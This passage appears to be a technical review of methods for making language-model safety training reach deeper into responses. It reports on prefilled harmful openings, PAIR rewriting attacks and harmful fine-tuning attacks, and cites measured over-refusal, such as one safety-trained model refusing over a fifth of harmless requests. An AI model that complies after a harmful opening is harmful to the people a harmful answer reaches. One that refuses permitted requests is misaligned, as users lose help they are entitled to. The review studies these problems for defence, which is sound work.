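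The formula describes the best possible model, but training may have trouble reaching it. The penalty's gradient on the raw score for recovery has size μp(1 − p), which is 0.0005 when μ is 5 and p is 0.0001. For a recovery example, the gradient on the first refusal token is 1 − p, which is almost 1 and about 2,000 times larger. Young offers the penalty as a theoretical basis for recovery examples, but the two would train a model quite differently, because the penalty has almost no effect where recovery is rarest, which is where recovery examples have the strongest effect.

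The calculation also applies the full KL penalty at every harmful opening. But in the objective as Young writes it, the KL term averages over the model's own answers, which seldom contain such openings, so the effective penalty could be much lower and the best shift larger.

Young reports no experiments with the penalty, so there is no direct evidence that it works. Anyone using it would also need to choose the recovery tokens carefully. Young's examples include "I", which can begin a refusal ("I cannot help with this") but also a compliant answer ("I would start with the lock"). Young also notes that stopping mid-answer may sometimes be worse than finishing the answer with proper context.

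### Pushing further from the base model

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, build their fix on the tokens that a base model still favours over its tuned version. They call it targeted completion. The model learns to match a teacher whose raw scores are

1.2 × tuned model's score − 0.2 × base model's score.

If the tuned model scores a token at 2 and the base model scores it at 4, the teacher scores it at 1.6, further in the direction that tuning moved it. In harmful contexts, the loss also penalises the squared raw scores of the 100 tokens that the base model scores highest.

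That penalty applies to the square of a token's score, so it pushes the score towards zero. With other scores unchanged, this makes a token less likely if its score was 6 but more likely if it was −6. The published results don't separate the penalty's effect from the teacher's.

The training used 330 harmful question-and-answer pairs, plus grade-school mathematics to preserve general ability. These are the shares of supplied harmful openings that led to harmful answers:

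| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

Scores on five general tests moved by at most 1.2 points. According to the paper's introduction, attacks fell by 96% to 98%, but in this table only Llama-2 improved that much. Qwen2.5 still failed on nearly half of the openings. On Llama-2, Bach and colleagues also tried recovery examples, which cut failures to 0.8%, so the more elaborate method did almost no better there than the simpler one.

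The starting rates are also hard to compare across papers, as are the results, because the openings, requests and judges all differ. Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on 23% of openings here and up to 57% in Qi's tests. A version with some extra refusal training failed on up to 84% in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*.

For Qwen3-8B, Bach's group sorted 384 replies by whether they were safe and whether they reasoned explicitly about safety. Training raised the number of safe replies from 15 to 321 and the number with such reasoning from 145 to 231. The researchers conclude that deeper alignment encourages the model to deliberate before it does harm. But after training, 85% of replies with explicit reasoning were safe, compared with 82% of those without it, so the training worked nearly as well when the model didn't deliberate.

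### Preference pairs in order of difficulty

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) keeps the DPO loss but changes the training data. Kumar and colleagues first checked the labels in two popular preference datasets. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a judge model classed 82% of the preferred answers as unsafe, because "preferred" meant only the safer of two answers. In the single-turn part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, it classed 87% of the rejected answers as safe, often because raters had rejected them for being unhelpful. Models trained on these pairs therefore received an inconsistent signal about safety at every token position.

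The group kept only pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one. To rank the pairs by difficulty, they had the untrained model answer each request and checked whether its answer was closer in meaning to the safe or the unsafe one. Training ran in three stages, from easy pairs to hard ones, with harder pairs added gradually within each stage. The model trained in each stage became the reference model for the next.

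They tested three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, using versions from which somebody had removed the original safety training. To see how deep the new training went, they took 200 unsafe answers and measured how much less likely each token had become:

suppression = ln P(token) before training − ln P(token) after training.

Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. A suppression of 3.3 makes a token 27 times less likely, and 9.0 makes it about 8,100 times less likely.

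Even the lower figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that DPO affects only the opening. However, the measurements used rejected answers from the same collection as the training data, and DPO explicitly makes such answers less likely. The measurements also end at position 128.

Replacing the reference model may account for much of the extra suppression. Under the exact solution for a KL penalty, one stage multiplies an answer's probability by exp(reward/β), before rescaling. If the same reward applied in all three stages, the total factor would be exp(3 × reward/β), the same as for one stage with β a third as large. Total suppression was about three times as large as with standard DPO. Running standard DPO with β at 0.033 instead of 0.1 would show how much of the extra suppression comes from the weaker effective KL penalty.

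Changing the reference can't explain the whole gain in safety. On three outside benchmarks, models trained with standard DPO gave harmful answers to 23.5% of requests, compared with 9.9% for the staged version. A comparison method that introduced hard pairs gradually but kept the original reference achieved 9.7 points of that 13.6-point reduction. When responses were started with harmful text, the staged models still failed 29% of the time for Llama-3 (down from 42% with standard DPO), 24% for Qwen3 (down from 60%) and 15% for Yi-1.5 (down from 34%).

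Scores for general knowledge and common sense stayed within about three points of those of standard DPO, and over-refusal on XSTest stayed at or near zero. Kumar and colleagues also trained the original releases, which still had their safety training. Those models already gave few harmful answers, so the improvement was small.

### Learning from the model's own answers

Safety training often makes a model worse at reasoning, which researchers call the safety tax. Fu and colleagues attribute part of this loss to making the model imitate fixed texts. In their method, the model writes its own answers, and a frozen copy with an extra instruction acts as the teacher. The instruction steers the copy towards refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. Training reduces the KL divergence between the model's and the copy's predictions at each token, so the model learns to behave as if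 it had the instruction.

The instruction has to be effective, so the group tested 30 before any training and kept the one that turned the most unsafe answers into safe ones. In trials with three models and three instructions, instructions that scored higher on this test always led to less harmful models.

They compared this with SFT on safe answers that the same model had written in advance. Each cell below gives the result before safety training, after SFT and after the new method:

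| Model | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless requests | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 66%, 19%, 15% | 0.2%, 24.4%, 7.6% | 51.7, 44.3, 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49%, 14%, 4% | 0.0%, 7.6%, 20.8% | 71.4, 67.8, 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27%, 1%, 2% | 0.5%, 14.9%, 11.3% | 84.0, 83.3, 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73%, 42%, 32% | 0.5%, 27.0%, 8.7% | 61.2, 57.6, 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 55%, 10%, 9% | 0.5%, 14.6%, 8.1% | 73.0, 71.1, 71.8 |

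The new method gave better reasoning scores than SFT for all five models, by three points on average. It also usually led to fewer needless refusals, but every model still refused far more harmless requests than it had at the start. For Qwen3-1.7B, the rate rose from zero to more than one in five.

The refusals in the table are from WildBenign, the harmless part of a larger collection of requests. On XSTest, the same Qwen3-1.7B's refusal rate rose only from 0.4% to 2.9%. A near-zero score on XSTest, like the one Kumar's group reports, is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't become too cautious. Averages can hide the problem too. Fu's overall safety score for this model was higher than with SFT, even though the model refused nearly three times as many WildBenign requests, because three of the score's five parts measure harmful answers.

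The method also taught models to recover from harmful openings supplied to them, although training included no such openings. The success rate of these attacks fell from 37.3% to 0% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 26.6% to 0.4% for R1-Distill-8B. This is probably because the models complied with many harmful requests early in training, so they had many chances to practice turning back from their own harmful answers, with the teacher guiding them at each token. A model that already refuses almost all harmful requests would get much less practice.

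PAIR is an attack in which another model keeps rewriting a request until it works. The method defended against it better than SFT did for two of the five models and worse for the other three.

### Changing only fifty tokens

Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, limit safety training to a short list of tokens so that it disturbs little else. Their teacher is the same model with a refusal direction, a vector that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, added to its hidden states. It refuses everything, even harmless requests. By comparing its predictions with the ordinary model's, the group found the 50 tokens that the added direction promotes most consistently. Training then uses the model's own answers to 100 harmful requests and minimises, at each position,

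sum over the 50 tokens of P_student × ln( P_student / P_teacher ).

This sum would be the KL divergence if it covered the whole vocabulary, and it would be lowest when student and teacher match. Because it covers only 50 tokens, it is lowest when the student gives each of them 1/e (about 37%) of the teacher's probability. If the teacher gives "I" a probability of 0.9, the loss stops falling once the student's probability reaches 0.33. This may be an advantage, since an exact copy of this teacher would refuse to help with anything.

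The average rate of harmful answers across seven safety benchmarks fell from 4.6% to 1.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 3.8% to 3.5% for Llama-3-8B. Average ability changed by less than a point in all four models. W-DOOR, a dual-objective method in the same comparison, lowered Llama-3-8B's average ability from 63.6 to 37.8 and its grade-school mathematics score from 66% to 1%. The drop in mathematics may be partly due to answers in a format that the test's scoring didn't recognize.

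Li and colleagues chose benchmarks that mostly pose harmful requests directly, without a harmful opening. Their results show that a small change that needs few resources can add some safety to models that already refuse well, but not whether those models would stop a harmful answer they had already begun.

### Guarding the opening instead

Another approach is to leave refusals dependent on the first few tokens and try to protect those tokens. Inserting extra assistant headers is a similar method. Qi and colleagues applied the idea of protecting early tokens to fine-tuning, where a customer trains a tuned model further on their own data.

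Six training steps on 100 harmful examples were enough to raise Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were in the first few tokens. Qi's group therefore changed the fine-tuning loss so that learning at a position slows down as the model moves away from its original predictions. They multiply the ordinary gradient at position t by

2σ( β_t × [ ln P_original(token) − ln P_new(token) ] ),

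where σ is the logistic function and a larger β_t gives stronger protection. At the start the two probabilities are equal and the multiplier is 1. Suppose training then raises a token's log-probability by 3 nats. With β_t = 2, the value for the second to fifth tokens, the multiplier drops to 0.005 and learning there nearly stops. With β_t = 0.1, the value from the sixth token on, it is still 0.85.

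After full fine-tuning on the harmful examples, Llama-2 gave harmful answers 88.9% of the time with the ordinary loss and 4.6% with the protected one. The protected loss also made harmless fine-tuning safer. After training on a summarisation dataset, the harmful rate was 23.4% with the ordinary loss and 3.2% with the protected one, with almost the same quality of summaries. The clearest drop in performance was in mathematics, where Llama-2 scored 37.4% with the protected loss instead of 41.7%, although Gemma's score did not fall.

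This protection helps only when whoever wants the model to stay safe also controls the fine-tuning, as when a company offers fine-tuning as a service. Anyone with a copy of the weights can fine-tune with the ordinary loss instead. The protection also doesn't improve the model's low chance of turning back after a harmful opening.

Bach and colleagues instead repaired the damage after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on an ordinary instruction dataset had raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful responses from 1.4% to 25.5%, and targeted completion lowered it to 1.0%. The model's score on grade-school mathematics rose from 72.4% to 78.1%, though the repair used training problems from the same benchmark. A developer would have to repeat the repair after each new round of fine-tuning.

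### Whether a larger late gap means a safer model

Several of these groups treat a larger late divergence from the base model as a sign that their fix reaches deep into the response. Qi's group used recovery examples that raised the divergence along harmful answers, but warns that KL divergence is a "neutral measure" that doesn't distinguish safer changes from more dangerous ones. The group relied on the attack tests to show that its model had improved.

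A formatting habit can produce a much larger divergence between a tuned model and its base model than a useful change in safety. If the tuned model gives a bullet point a 90% chance where the base model gives it 10% and prefers a number, the divergence is 1.76 nats. Raising the chance of a late refusal from 0.01% to 2% produces a divergence of 0.09 nats, about a twentieth as much.

Some methods also widen the gap between the tuned and base models by design. When Bach's group penalised tokens the base model favoured during generation, the divergence around the twentieth token rose from about 0.5 nats to about 6, and harmful four-token openings succeeded 0.2% of the time, down from 47.5%. Penalising those tokens would push the two models apart even if the base model's preferences were harmless, so the rise in divergence isn't separate evidence of safety.

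Kumar's staged models made unsafe tokens thousands of times less likely deep into an answer, yet they still gave harmful answers after 15% to 29% of supplied openings. Suppressing the words of one unsafe answer leaves many other ways to word it. In Fu's work, the training signal was strongest in the first few tokens, yet two of the five models resisted every supplied opening in the test. A large gap late in the answer is therefore not enough for safety, and it may not be necessary, at least after short openings.

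A more direct measure is how often a model breaks off a harmful answer at depths far beyond those it was trained on. Running the same test on harmless answers would catch models that have learned to break off any long text. Of the recovery methods here, only Qi's has results at 500 tokens, and another group measured them.

### Fixes for honesty and style

All of these methods were designed to improve refusals. Their tests of other behaviour mostly use short answers and check that nothing got worse. Bach's group did test accuracy with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Making the tokens favoured by the base model less likely raised Llama-3.1's score from 45.6 to 46.3. TruthfulQA doesn't require long answers, so it can't show whether accuracy holds up late in a long answer.

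Recovery examples could be adapted for honesty. An example might state a wrong date for a bridge's opening and then correct it. The wrong sentence would be left out of the loss, as with Qi's harmful openings, to avoid teaching the model to write it. The training would also need examples in which a true statement is not retracted, or the model might learn to retract correct facts, much as safety-trained models refuse harmless requests. For character, the example could be a long conversation in which the assistant slips out of its role and then returns to it.

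Building such data for corrections would be harder than for refusals. "I cannot help with that" fits almost any harmful request, so the same refusal can follow thousands of different openings, and a list of 50 tokens covers much of what the model has to learn. Each correction, however, has to contain the right date, which somebody has to check.
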